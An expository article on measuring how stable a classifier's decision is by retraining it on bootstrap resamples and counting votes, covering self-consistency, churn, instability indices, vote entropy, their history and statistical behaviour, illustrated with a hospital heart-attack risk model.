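# Agreement among bootstrap-resampled models as a measure of how stable a classifier's decision is

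## What is an agreement score, and how is it computed?

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "high risk" and "low risk". Developers build one by running a learning algorithm on a training set, a collection of past inputs whose correct classes they already know. A different training set would have produced a slightly different classifier, which would assign most inputs to the same class but some to another. An agreement score measures how much a single input's class depends on which training set the developers collected. To compute it, one retrains the classifier many times on random resamples of its training data and counts how many of the resulting models put the input in each class.

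Suppose a hospital uses the records of 500 heart-attack patients to fit a model of the risk of dying within 30 days, and its doctors order closer monitoring for anyone whose estimated risk is 0.20 or higher. The model estimates a new patient's risk at 0.22. We can't tell from that estimate alone whether it would still be at or above 0.20 if the hospital had treated a different 500 patients from the same population. With one learning algorithm the estimate might stay between 0.21 and 0.23 whichever 500 patients were used, and with another it might range from 0.05 to 0.60.

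The line at 0.20 is a threshold, and many classifiers have one. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe a classifier that estimates the probability of class 1 as r(x) and outputs class 1 whenever r(x) ≥ τ. They set the threshold τ = C₀₁/(C₀₁ + C₁₀), where C₀₁ is the cost of a false positive and C₁₀ is the cost of a false negative. A hospital that counts a missed death as four times as bad as unnecessary monitoring therefore gets a threshold of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20.

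The doctors are uncertain about this patient in two ways. Even if a model gave them the true risk, they would not know whether the patient will die. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty about the outcome that remains even when the true class probabilities are known. The doctors also do not know whether the true risk is 0.22 or something else. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true class probabilities.

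Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011) illustrate the difference with coins in *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers*. A classifier with ample data on a coin that has a 0.55 chance of heads will always predict heads and be wrong 45% of the time, and more data will not improve it. They then imagine a machine that flips coins of several colours and a committee of four models, each with its own estimate of the chance of heads for each colour. For red coins the estimates are 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60, so all four models predict heads. For blue coins they are 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55, so the committee splits two against two, even though a blue flip is about as hard to predict as a red one. Green flips are on average easier to predict than red ones, but the committee still splits three to one because its estimates are 0.48, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95.

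So an agreement score reflects only the part of epistemic uncertainty that moves the estimate across the threshold. The models can vote unanimously on a red coin and still be wrong nearly half the time.

### Resampling the training data

Recruiting another 500 patients and refitting the model, many times over, would show how the model changes with the training sample, but this is practical only in a simulation. The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, needs no new data. It treats the training set as a stand-in for the population and draws new training sets from it.

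A bootstrap sample consists of n examples drawn at random *with replacement* from a training set of n examples. Each example is put back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given example misses all n draws is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e ≈ 0.368 as n grows. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1994) derives the probability that an example appears at least once, 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632. The number of copies of an example approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so about 37% of examples are absent, 37% appear once, 18% twice and 8% three times or more. A bootstrap sample of the hospital's records has 500 rows but only about 316 different patients.

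*Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) describes the full procedure for models that estimate a person's risk. Here is that procedure in terms of classes.

1. Run the learning procedure on the full training set of n examples. The result is the original model, the one whose decisions are in question. Record the class it gives to each input of interest.
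2. Draw a bootstrap sample of n examples from the training set.
3. Run the same learning procedure, from start to finish, on the bootstrap sample. The result is a resampled model.
4. Apply the resampled model to the same inputs as in step 1 and record the classes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are B resampled models. Riley and Collins suggest a B of at least 200, while Cooper and colleagues typically use 101.
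6. For each input, count the models that chose each class and divide by B.

The quotient in step 6 is called the vote share, or consensus score. Here, v_B denotes the share among B resampled models, and v denotes its limit as B goes to infinity with the training set held fixed.

In step 2, the bootstrap sample has to be as large as the training set, because a model's instability depends on how much data it was trained on. Resamples of 250 patients would show how much a model trained on 250 patients varies, which is more than the hospital's model varies.

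In step 3, "the learning procedure" covers everything that turns a training set into a classifier. If the developers picked 7 predictors out of 30 by a stepwise search, tuned a penalty by cross-validation and then chose the threshold from the data, all three steps have to be repeated for each resampled model. Keeping the 7 predictors fixed would hide every change of class that a different choice of predictors would have caused. Riley and Collins give a less obvious example. They split a data set of 752 patients at random, growing a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on 452 and using the other 300 to correct its risk estimates. The random split is then part of the learning procedure, so every repetition needs a new one. They also acknowledge that some steps are hard to automate. An analyst who chose the shape of a curve by looking at a plot cannot look at 200 plots,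 so the repetitions have to use an approximation.

Breiman's work shows how the training of resampled models can come to differ slightly from that of the original. In his 1994 experiments, he grew each tree on a bootstrap sample and pruned it by cross-validation, as he had pruned the original tree. In the journal version, *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996), he instead used the entire original training set to choose how far to prune each resampled tree. This was a sensible shortcut for his purpose, which was accuracy, but it would be a flaw when measuring stability, because the original tree was pruned without outside data and the resampled trees would all be pruned using the same data.

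It is useful to store the estimated risks from step 4 as well as the classes, because votes at any other threshold can then be computed without retraining. The risks also show variation that the votes can hide. If 101 resampled models put one patient between 0.21 and 0.23 and another between 0.21 and 0.90, both patients get a unanimous vote at a threshold of 0.20. Riley and Collins therefore also report the average absolute difference between the resampled models' estimates and the original model's estimate for the same person, and the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled estimates. They call this range a stability interval rather than a confidence interval because a confidence interval implies a true value that it is likely to contain, and a person's "true" risk is hard to pin down.

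### Which inputs to score

There are three options for which inputs to score in step 4. Riley and Collins score the patients in the training set. Cooper and colleagues first set aside a test set, draw their bootstrap samples only from the remaining cases, and score the test cases. The third option is to score each training case using only the votes of models whose bootstrap samples left it out, usually called out-of-bag votes.

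The choice matters because about 63% of the resampled models will have had any given training case, with its recorded class, in their training data. How far this distorts the vote depends on the learning procedure. The extreme case is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an input the class of the most similar training example. A training case is its own nearest neighbour, so every model trained on it returns its recorded class, and that class gets at least about 63% of the votes regardless of the other data. Suppose a clerk entered the wrong outcome for one patient, and all similar patients had the other outcome. The wrong class wins with a vote share of about 0.63 if all the models are counted, but gets no votes if only the out-of-bag models are. Fully grown decision trees behave in much the same way. The three options should give similar scores for a logistic regression with seven predictors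 and several thousand patients, because no single patient moves its coefficients much.

With out-of-bag scoring, only about 37% of the models count for each case, so 101 resampled models leave around 37 votes, and 200 leave around 74. Measures that compare models two at a time lose more, because they can use only the cases absent from both bootstrap samples, which are 0.368², or about 14%, of the training set for each pair. The method in the software manual by Philipp, Strobl and colleagues (2023), *Stability Assessment of Statistical Learning Methods*, compares models this way. The manual offers all three options, with out-of-bag scoring as the default.

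Held-out cases avoid these difficulties but leave a smaller training set. If the hospital keeps back 100 of its 500 patients, the scores describe a model built on 400. A new patient who arrives after the hospital has built its model is held out automatically, without shrinking the training set, and the hospital can run the patient's record through all B models. That is the right calculation for the example's question of whether *this* patient's class would have changed. Scores on training cases are better suited to the check Riley and Collins had in mind, which developers can make before a model goes into use, when the training data are often all they have.

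### From votes to other measures

Say the hospital fits 101 resampled models and 80 of them put the new patient at or above 0.20. The vote share for "high risk" is 80/101, or 0.79. Several other measures in the literature are functions of the same count. Converting between them is useful because the same cut-off can look much stricter or looser on one scale than on another.

Riley and Collins define the classification instability index as the fraction of resampled models that disagree with the original model about the input. The original model put the patient at 0.22, hence at high risk, and 21 of the 101 resampled models disagree, so the index is 21/101 = 0.21. If the original model had put the patient at 0.19 and the resampled models' votes were the same, the other 80 would disagree and the index would be 0.79. An index above one half means that most resampled models disagree with the original,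 which one can tell from the vote share only by also knowing the original model's class.

Self-consistency, the measure of Cooper and colleagues, makes no reference to the original model. It is the probability that two models from the same learning procedure, trained on different data sets of the same size, give the input the same class. To estimate it, they compare the resampled models in pairs. If B₀ models vote for class 0 and B₁ for class 1, there are B(B − 1)/2 pairs of different models, and the two members disagree in B₀ × B₁ of them. Hence

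self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

For the patient, 80 × 21 = 1,680 of the 5,050 pairs disagree, which gives a self-consistency of 0.67. Churn, the probability that two retrained models give the input different classes, is 1 minus the self-consistency, or 0.33 here.

Cooper and colleagues derived this formula from a definition of variance as the average loss when one model's output is treated as the prediction and another's as the truth. When the two kinds of mistake have different costs, C₀₁ and C₁₀, that variance is (C₀₁ + C₁₀)·B₀·B₁/(B(B − 1)). Costs of 1 and 4 imply the same threshold as costs of 10 and 40, and therefore the same decisions and votes, but the second pair makes the variance ten times larger (8.3 instead of 0.83 for the example patient). Leaving the costs out of the formula removes this problem. The costs still affect the score indirectly, because they set the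 threshold and the threshold determines the votes.

When B is large, self-consistency is close to 1 − 2v(1 − v), where v is the vote share of either class. Solving for the larger share gives

v = ½ · (1 + √(2 × self-consistency − 1)).

Cooper and colleagues illustrate their method with a self-consistency cut-off of 0.75, below which their combined classifier declines to answer. Meeting it requires a majority vote share of ½(1 + √0.5), or about 0.85. With 101 models, a vote of 86 to 15 gives a self-consistency of 0.745 and just misses the cut-off, while 87 to 14 gives 0.759 and passes. Misreading 0.75 as the share of models that must agree would make the test much weaker.

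The table gives the conversions for two classes and large B. The fourth column assumes that the original model's prediction matches the majority vote; if it does not, the instability index equals the vote share in the first column. The last column gives the vote entropy, which is more useful with several classes.

| Vote share of the larger class | Self-consistency | Churn | Instability index | Normalised vote entropy |
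|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Self-consistency changes little when the vote is close to evenly split. It rises by only 0.02 when the majority's share of the votes goes from 50% to 60%, but by 0.18 when the share goes from 90% to 100%. Its minimum is 0.5, or slightly less for finite B (with 101 models, a split of 51 to 50 gives the lowest possible value, 0.495). A self-consistency of 0.52 is therefore close to the worst possible result, although it looks average on a scale from 0 to 1.

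Churn is the average instability index we would get if the original model were itself a random draw from the same pool as the resampled models. With probability v it would choose class 1 and have an index of 1 − v, and with probability 1 − v it would choose class 0 and have an index of v. The average is therefore 2v(1 − v), which is the formula for churn. For the example patient, this is 0.33, which lies between the two possible index values of 0.21 and 0.79. The instability index thus describes the decision the hospital actually made, while churn describes how the learning procedure treats this patient in general.

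Churn is often reported as an average over a whole test set, which can hide how disagreement is spread across inputs. Average churn of 0.10 could mean that every input has a vote share of about 0.95, or that a fifth of the inputs have evenly split votes and the rest are unanimous. The difference matters to the people being classified. Average agreement can also be high by chance when one class is rare. Two models that each label a random 5% of patients as high risk, without regard to their records, will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90%, of them. To correct for this, the package by Philipp and colleagues offers Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the result by its largest possible value. This correction makes sense only for a set of inputs, not for a single one.

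### More than two classes

With three or more classes, one number no longer determines all the others. The simplest summary is the top share, the vote share of the most popular class. The margin is the top share minus the runner-up's share. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) lists a consensus margin and vote entropy among the common ways to measure disagreement in a committee of models.

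Vote entropy uses all the shares. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan take the entropy of the votes and divide it by the largest value it could have:

D = −(1 / log min(B, C)) × Σ (V_c / B) · log(V_c / B),

where C is the number of classes and V_c the number of votes for class c. (They write k for the number of models.) The result is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when the votes are as widely spread as they can be. The minimum in the denominator is there because a committee of three models cannot spread its votes over more than three classes, however many there are.

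Self-consistency also extends to this case. Counting the agreeing pairs in each class and dividing their total by the number of all pairs gives Σ V_c(V_c − 1) / (B(B − 1)), which is approximately the sum of the squared vote shares when B is large.

These summaries can rank inputs in opposite orders. Suppose 100 resampled models vote among three possible diagnoses, splitting 50, 50 and 0 for one patient and 50, 25 and 25 for another. Both patients have a top share of 0.50. The margin is 0 for the first patient and 0.25 for the second, so by margin the second diagnosis is more settled. The normalised entropy is 0.63 for the first and 0.95 for the second, so by entropy the second diagnosis is less settled. Self-consistency, at about 0.50 and 0.37, gives the same ranking as entropy. Both rankings are valid, but they suit different purposes. The margin is the relevant figure when the concern is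 that a slightly different training set would have put another diagnosis on top. Entropy is more useful for judging how many diagnoses remain plausible, for instance when deciding which tests to order.

### Where the idea came from

Medical statisticians began the practice of refitting a model on bootstrap samples to see what changes, using models of survival time. *The bootstrap and identification of prognostic factors* (1985) describes a model of outcomes in childhood leukaemia, built on data from 224 patients, and uses 100 bootstrap samples to check which predictors a stepwise search would select. In *Bootstrap investigation of the stability of a cox regression model*, Altman and Andersen (1989) ran a similar check on a clinical trial of the drug azathioprine in patients with a chronic liver disease, with 100 bootstrap samples and 17 candidate variables. They also computed a bootstrap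 interval for each patient's prediction. Riley and Collins, who trace their own method back to this work, note that these intervals were markedly wider than those from the original model alone. This is to be expected, because an interval from a single fitted model is calculated as if its list of variables had been fixed in advance.

Neither study counted votes, because neither model sorted patients into classes. Peter Turney's 1994 technical note, *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, gave a definition for classifiers. Turney had been using decision trees to find the causes of low yield in a factory. The process engineers had good reason to think that the causes were fairly constant, so they lost confidence when new batches of data produced radically different trees, even when he could show that the trees were accurate. Turney borrowed from Schaffer the notion of the agreement of two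 classifiers, which is the probability that they assign a random input to the same class. He defined the stability of a learning algorithm as the expected agreement of two classifiers it produces from independent data sets. In the terms used here, this is self-consistency averaged over inputs.

Two of his choices differ from later practice. First, he estimated stability by repeatedly splitting the data at random into halves and training on each half, so the two training sets never overlap but each contains only half the data. Second, he preferred to draw the test inputs uniformly from all possible combinations of attributes, including combinations that never occur. Two attributes may be so closely correlated in real data that a tree can use either one. Two trees that use different ones would agree on nearly every real case, and he wanted the measure to expose the difference. That suits an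 engineer who reads the tree to learn about the factory. Agreement on impossible patients is irrelevant to a patient who wants to know whether a decision would have been the same, and later measures use real inputs.

Breiman's technical report on bagging followed in September 1994. Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", follows the steps above, with 50 bootstrap samples in his classification experiments, and then predicts the class with the most votes. Breiman showed that this majority vote is often more accurate than a single model when the learning procedure is unstable. Bagging outputs only the winning class, so a vote of 26 to 24 and a vote of 50 to 0 give the same prediction, although the counts that distinguish them are available in every bagged classifier. Breiman did use Q(j|x) for the frequency with which models from many independent training sets would choose class j for input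 x. This is the population share, written π here, and he distinguished it from P(j|x), the probability that the input belongs to class j.

In their work on active learning, Argamon-Engelson and Dagan wanted to reduce the amount of text labelled by hand, so they had annotators label only the examples on which a committee of models disagreed. They sampled the models from a probability distribution over the model's parameters given the data so far, rather than by the bootstrap, but the votes likewise show how much the models agree.

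Philipp, Rusch and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Stability of Results from Supervised Statistical Learning*, later put the various resampling schemes and similarity measures into one framework. They used it to show that stability depends on both the algorithm and the data. Decision trees, for example, have a reputation for instability but can give stable results when a tree can represent the true relationship. A low agreement score on one dataset therefore doesn't show that the algorithm is unstable in general.

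The word "stability" has a different meaning in learning theory, where it refers to how much a model's loss changes when a single training example is removed or replaced. *Stability of Decision Trees and Logistic Regression* (Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev, 2019) uses definitions of this kind, which serve mainly to bound a model's error on new data. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule has an expected change in loss of at most 1/n when one of n examples is removed. A bootstrap sample leaves out more than a third of the examples and duplicates others, so an algorithm can be stable in the learning-theory sense and still produce bootstrap models that disagree about a particular patient.

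## What does the share of votes estimate?

The hospital wants to know whether its new patient would still count as high risk if it had treated a different 500 people. The population share, π, measures this as the fraction of models that would put the patient at or above 0.20 if the hospital could train each one on 500 fresh records from the same population. The hospital instead has v_B = 80/101, or 0.79, from resampling its one set of records. Fitting more resampled models brings v_B closer to v, the share among infinitely many models resampled from the same data. *Estimating the Algorithmic Variance of Randomized Ensembles via the Bootstrap* (Lopes, 2019) studies this kind of convergence, in which the ensemble grows while the training set stays fixed. Fitting more models does not reduce the gap between v and π, because every resampled model learns from the same 500 patients.

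One can measure π directly only in a simulation. Riley and Collins drew 1,000 separate training sets of 100 people from an artificial population and fitted a model to each. One person with a true risk of about 0.5 received estimates ranging from 0.14 to 0.85. The fraction of those estimates above a given threshold is that person's π, apart from simulation error. With real data, Riley and Collins use the bootstrap, and they describe the classification instability index as an estimate of the probability that a different model would have classified the person differently. Cooper and colleagues likewise define self-consistency in terms of fresh training sets and estimate it from resampled ones. Both methods therefore substitute v for π, and how well that works depends on the learning procedure.

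Neither v nor π is the probability that the patient will die. Suppose the patient's true risk of death is 0.22 and π is 0.80. "High risk" is then the right class given the hospital's costs, and 80% of models would choose it, but the patient will probably survive. If we treat the class as a forecast of death or survival, a randomly chosen model would be right with probability 0.80 × 0.22 + 0.20 × 0.78, or about 0.33.

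π is also not the probability that the class is right. If the true risk were 0.15 and the learning procedure overestimated the risk of patients like this one, π could still be 0.80, or even 1. Cooper and colleagues note that a procedure can be perfectly self-consistent and wrong. They also distinguish self-consistency from calibration, which is how well estimated probabilities match observed outcomes. Calculating self-consistency does not require the outcome of the case being scored.

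### When the estimate varies smoothly

Logistic regression with a fixed list of predictors is the simplest case, because its risk estimates shift only slightly when a few patients change. Let θ be the average estimate that the patient would get from models trained on fresh samples of 500, let s be the standard deviation of those estimates (their standard error), and let t be the threshold. If the estimates roughly follow a normal distribution, then

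π = Φ((θ − t)/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The hospital does not know θ. It has one draw from this distribution, its own estimate of 0.22, and the bootstrap scatters the resampled estimates around that draw. Suppose the bootstrap gets the spread right. If the original estimate lies d above the threshold, then

v = Φ(d/s).

For the example patient, d is 0.02 and Φ⁻¹(0.79) is 0.81, so s must be about 0.025.

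The original estimate misses θ by a random error with standard deviation s. Dividing that error by s gives the relation between the two shares:

Φ⁻¹(v) = Φ⁻¹(π) + Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable whose value depends on which 500 patients the hospital happened to treat. A vote records only the side of the threshold on which an estimate falls, so the formulas also hold if the estimates are normal on some other increasing scale, such as the log-odds.

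An error of one unit on the normal scale is large. The 90% interval for Φ⁻¹(π) is 0.81 ± 1.645, which corresponds to a range for π of 0.20 to 0.99. So a patient with 80 votes out of 101 could be one whom nearly all fresh models would call high risk, or one whom four in five would call low risk.

We can also give a single best guess of the chance that a fresh model puts the patient above the threshold. The hospital's estimate and the estimate from a fresh sample have independent errors around θ, so the difference between them has variance 2s². If every value of θ near the threshold was equally plausible beforehand, the chance is Φ(Φ⁻¹(v)/√2). For the example patient this is 0.72, a little less than the vote share. The table gives the same calculation for other shares.

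| Vote share v | Chance that a model trained on fresh data chooses the same class | 90% range for π |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05–0.95 |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.08–0.97 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.21–0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.36–1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.50–1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75–1.00 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.93–1.00 |

A vote share of 0.95 corresponds to an instability index of 0.05, but the chance that a new data set would reverse the decision is about 0.12. That chance falls to 0.05 when the vote share is 0.99.

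More patient records leave Z as variable as before, but they narrow the band of patients for whom v and π can differ much, since that band extends only a few standard errors to either side of the threshold. For a patient with θ = 0.22 and s = 0.025, π is about 0.79. Four times as many records would halve s and raise π to about 0.95. Sixteen times as many would raise π above 0.999, and v would then almost certainly be close to 1 as well.

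The formula also provides a way to check its assumptions without extra computation. In the smooth case, v exceeds one half exactly when the original model puts the input above the threshold. If the original model estimates the patient's risk at 0.19, below the threshold, but 80 of the 101 resampled models vote "high risk", the resampled estimates are not centred on the original estimate, and neither the formula nor the table applies.

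### Inputs on the boundary

For an input with θ exactly at the threshold, π is one half and v equals Φ(Z). Because Z is standard normal, Φ(Z) is uniform, so v is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Analyzing Bagging*, derive this result for a decision that depends on whether a sample mean falls below a fixed point. Half of all training sets would reverse the decision on such an input, yet v will be at least 0.95 or at most 0.05 for one such input in ten.

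That rate is an average over training sets. Within a single hospital's data, the model makes much of the same error on patients with similar records. If it overestimates the risk for one 80-year-old with low blood pressure, it probably does so for other patients like that, and a group of patients on the boundary can all get high vote shares together.

An even split is just as hard to interpret. Cooper and colleagues fitted 100 logistic regression models to resamples of a data set on reoffending. The models agreed completely about one person and split evenly over another, whose classification the researchers call effectively random. In the smooth case, an even split shows only that the original model's estimate lies almost on the threshold. A different training set could have moved the estimate well away from the threshold, and the table's range for π is 0.05 to 0.95.

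The same problem affects estimates of churn, the probability that two models trained on fresh samples disagree. On the boundary, this probability is 1/2. Two resampled models disagree with probability 2v(1 − v), which averages 2(1/2 − 1/3) = 1/3 when v is uniform. The bootstrap therefore understates churn by a third, on average, for the inputs with the least stable decisions. Far from the boundary, the bootstrap overstates churn, which can be checked by averaging 2v(1 − v) over the distribution of Z for other values of π.

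| Population share π | True churn | Average churn between resampled models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The two columns cross at a π of about 0.86. An input on the boundary can only appear more settled than it is, because any error in the original estimate moves it away from the threshold. An input far from the boundary already has a churn close to zero, so an error that moves it further out barely lowers it, while an error that moves it towards the threshold can raise it a lot.

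These errors can cancel in averages over many inputs. Suppose the inputs in a test set are spread evenly across the range within a few standard errors of the threshold. The random error then moves as many inputs into any part of that range as out of it, so the expected average churn between resampled models equals the true average. An average churn of 0.10 is therefore a fair summary of how a smooth procedure behaves on a test set, even though individual people's scores may be far off. Under the same assumptions, the average instability index is too low by a factor of √2, so a true reversal rate of 10% would appear as about 7%. This happens because the index measures disagreement with the original model, which is at the centre of the resampled estimates, whereas estimates from fresh samples centre on θ.

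### Bagging as smoothing

Bühlmann and Yu wanted to explain why bagging improves accuracy, and their explanation also describes how v behaves as a statistic. A single model's decision jumps from 0 to 1 as the sample mean passes the threshold. Averaging the decisions over bootstrap samples replaces the jump with the curve Φ(d/s), which rises gradually. More generally, Buja and Stuetzle (2016) prove in *Smoothing Effects of Bagging* that the bagged version of a statistic is always smooth in a precise mathematical sense, even if the statistic itself is rough or unstable. Giving one patient slightly more weight can reverse a single model's decision, but it can change v only slightly.

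Smoothing reduces variance. On the boundary, a single decision is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has a variance of 1/4, while v is uniform and has a variance of 1/12. Away from the boundary, v is biased. Its average over training sets is Φ(Φ⁻¹(π)/√2), which is closer to one half than π is, by up to 0.08. Bühlmann and Yu find that the reduction in variance outweighs this bias as long as the threshold is within about 2.3 standard errors of θ, which means π is between about 0.01 and 0.99. So v is a better estimate of π than the original model's single 0 or 1, but it is still rough, with a standard deviation of 0.29 on the boundary.

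In the smooth case, the majority vote is no more accurate than the original model, because the two always agree. Bagging changes decisions when a small change in the training data can abruptly change the fitted model. Bühlmann and Yu's example is a regression that keeps a predictor only if its estimated coefficient is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true coefficient is exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all training sets produce a model that includes the predictor. Bagging averages the models with and without the predictor, which substantially reduces prediction error when the true coefficient is between about 1 and 3 standard errors, and slightly increases it when the true coefficient is zero.

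For agreement scores, the example shows when a single standard error is not an adequate description. Suppose the hospital selects its predictors in this way, and a patient is at high risk only if the model includes diabetes. The resampled estimates then form two clusters, one on each side of the threshold, and v is roughly the fraction of resampled models that include diabetes. As before, if half of all fresh samples would produce a model that includes diabetes, this fraction will vary over almost the whole range from 0 to 1 from one original sample to another.

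Decision trees have such jumps at every split. Bühlmann and Yu show that the estimated position of a split approaches its limit at the rate n^(−1/3), so halving its error takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. They also show that the errors do not follow a normal distribution. The bootstrap does not reproduce the distribution of the estimate here, even with unlimited data. Bühlmann concludes in *Bagging, Boosting and Ensemble Methods* that bagging still smooths a tree's predictions in some way, but that nobody knows by how much. The figures in the two tables therefore cannot be used to judge a vote among trees.

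### Nearest neighbours and fully grown trees

The nearest-neighbour rule is far from the smooth case, and its votes can be calculated exactly. For a new input, each resampled model returns the class of the closest training example in its bootstrap sample. The closest example in the full training set is in that sample, and so decides the vote, with probability 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. The second closest decides if it is present and the closest is not, which has probability 1/e − 1/e², or 0.23. The third closest decides with probability 0.09 and the fourth with probability 0.03. *Optimal weighted nearest neighbour classifiers* (2011) describes the same approximately geometric decay. The vote share of a class is the sum of these probabilities over the neighbours that belong to it, so three or four training examples determine nearly all of it.

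These weights do not depend on the size of the training set. As the training set grows, the neighbours move closer to the input, and the probability that each belongs to a given class approaches the probability at the input itself. The red coins come up heads 55% of the time. With ample data, a logistic regression almost always estimates a chance of heads above one half, so both π and v approach 1. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the result of a single past flip, so it predicts heads for 55% of training sets, however large they are, and π stays at 0.55. For this rule, the population share equals the probability of the outcome. *Infinite random forests for imbalanced classification tasks* (2024) attributes the variance that remains in the limit to the randomness of the nearest neighbour's class.

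The vote share v averages 0.55 but does not converge to it either. Its variance is 0.46 times that of a single flip, so its standard deviation is 0.34. It reaches 0.95 only if the three closest flips all came up heads, and falls to 0.05 only if all three came up tails. The probability of one or the other is 0.55³ + 0.45³, or 0.26. So for about a quarter of training sets, at least 95% of the resampled models agree on a prediction that is hardly better than a guess. The closest example alone contributes 0.63 to one side, so v is never between 0.37 and 0.63, apart from the noise of a finite ensemble. Churn between resampled models averages 54% of the true churn, whatever the probability of the outcome, so the understatement applies to all inputs and not just those near the boundary, as it did in the smooth case.

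A vote over full-size bootstrap samples always gives the same class as the original rule, because the closest example holds a majority of the weight. Hall and Samworth (2005), in *Properties of bagged nearest neighbour classifiers*, prove that bagging improves the rule in large samples only if each resample is smaller than 69% of the training set. With resamples of r × n examples, the closest example decides each resample's vote with probability 1 − e^(−r), which is below one half when r is less than log 2, or 0.69.

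Smaller resamples spread the weight over more neighbours. If each contains a tenth as many examples as the training set, the closest neighbour has a weight of 0.10, the second 0.09 and the third 0.08, and the standard deviation of the red coin's vote share falls from 0.34 to 0.11. *On the Rate of Convergence of the Bagged Nearest Neighbor Estimate* (Biau, Cérou and Guyader, 2010) shows that if the resample size grows at a suitable rate, the bagged estimate converges to the true average outcome at the input, which for class labels coded 0 and 1 is the probability of label 1. Small resamples normally describe a model trained on less data, but with plentiful data the nearest-neighbour rule's π hardly depends on n, so here the smaller resamples estimate π better too.

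A fully grown decision tree resembles the nearest-neighbour rule. It splits the data until each leaf contains examples of only one class, often a single example, and gives a new input the class of the leaf it lands in. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) treats trees as adaptive nearest-neighbour methods, in which the data determine which examples count as near, and shows that bagged trees are also methods of this kind. Biau and Devroye (2010) relate random forests to a version in which an example counts as a neighbour if the box with that example and the input at opposite corners contains no other example. Resampling changes the splits as well as the examples, so more neighbours take part in the vote than under the plain rule, and the weights 0.63, 0.23 and 0.09 no longer hold exactly. But each tree's vote still comes from the recorded outcome of one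 or a few cases. A vote of 60 to 40 among such trees may mean that 40% of similar patients died, even if a different 500 patients would have produced almost the same mixture. Among logistic regressions, the same vote means that the estimated risk is close to the threshold.

### Is a vote share a confidence level?

Biologists have argued since the 1980s about whether a vote share of 0.95 means 95% confidence in the result, which for a classifier is the predicted class. An evolutionary tree groups species by common descent, and Felsenstein (1985), in *Confidence Limits on Phylogenies*, proposed a way to measure the support for a group. His method resamples the characters on which the tree is based, such as positions in a DNA sequence, builds a new tree from each resample and counts how many trees contain the group. If at least 95% of them do, he considered the evidence for the group statistically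 significant.

Hillis and Bull (1993), in *An Empirical-Test of Bootstrapping as a Method for Assessing Confidence*, distinguished two things the share might measure. It might measure repeatability, the probability that a new sample of characters would yield the same group, which corresponds to π, or accuracy, the probability that the group is real. They tested both interpretations with computer simulations and with a family tree of organisms they had bred in the laboratory. They found that the share was an unbiased but highly imprecise measure of repeatability. The smooth case gives nearly the same result, with a bias of at most 0.08 and a standard deviation of up to 0.29. They considered the share consistently too low as a measure of accuracy.

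Efron, Halloran and Holmes (1996), in *Bootstrap confidence levels for phylogenetic trees*, disputed the second finding. An original estimate has variance s² around the truth. A resampled estimate has the same variance around the original, so its variance around the truth is 2s². Resampled trees therefore match the true tree less often than original trees do. In the smooth case, if 99% of original models would put an input on the correct side of the threshold, the average vote share for that side is 95%. Efron and colleagues argue that this is not a bias, because the bootstrap uses the differences between the resampled estimates and the original to learn about the unknown difference between the original and the truth. It was never meant to compare resampled estimates with the truth.

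On that view, the share of votes should be judged by how often it is high when the claim it supports is false. If θ is exactly at the threshold, v is uniform and exceeds 0.95 for 5% of training sets. This happens even less often if θ is below the threshold. The share therefore meets the requirement for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 1 − v is a p-value for the hypothesis that θ does not exceed the threshold. The uniform scatter that makes v a poor estimate of π is also what makes it a valid confidence level. For the example patient, the hospital can be 79% confident that θ is above 0.20, but it knows very little about π.

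The 5% error rate applies to a patient the hospital picks before looking at the votes. Felsenstein gave the same warning about evolutionary trees, because biologists often choose which group to examine only after seeing the tree. An analyst who searches 1,000 patients for vote shares above 0.95 will find some whose θ is on the other side of the threshold.

### Curved boundaries and more than two classes

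The vote share matches the confidence level exactly only if the boundary between the classes is flat. This boundary lies in the space of possible data summaries, such as regression coefficients, and separates the values that put the patient in one class from those that put the patient in the other. Efron and colleagues compare two cases in a plane, with an estimate at the point (4.5, 0) and a standard error of 1 in every direction. If the other class occupies the region left of a vertical line at 3, the share and the confidence level are both 0.933, which is Φ(1.5). If it occupies only a disc of radius 3 around the origin, the estimate is still 1.5 from the boundary, but the share rises to 0.949 because some resampled points land left of the line but outside the disc. The confidence level falls to 0.914.

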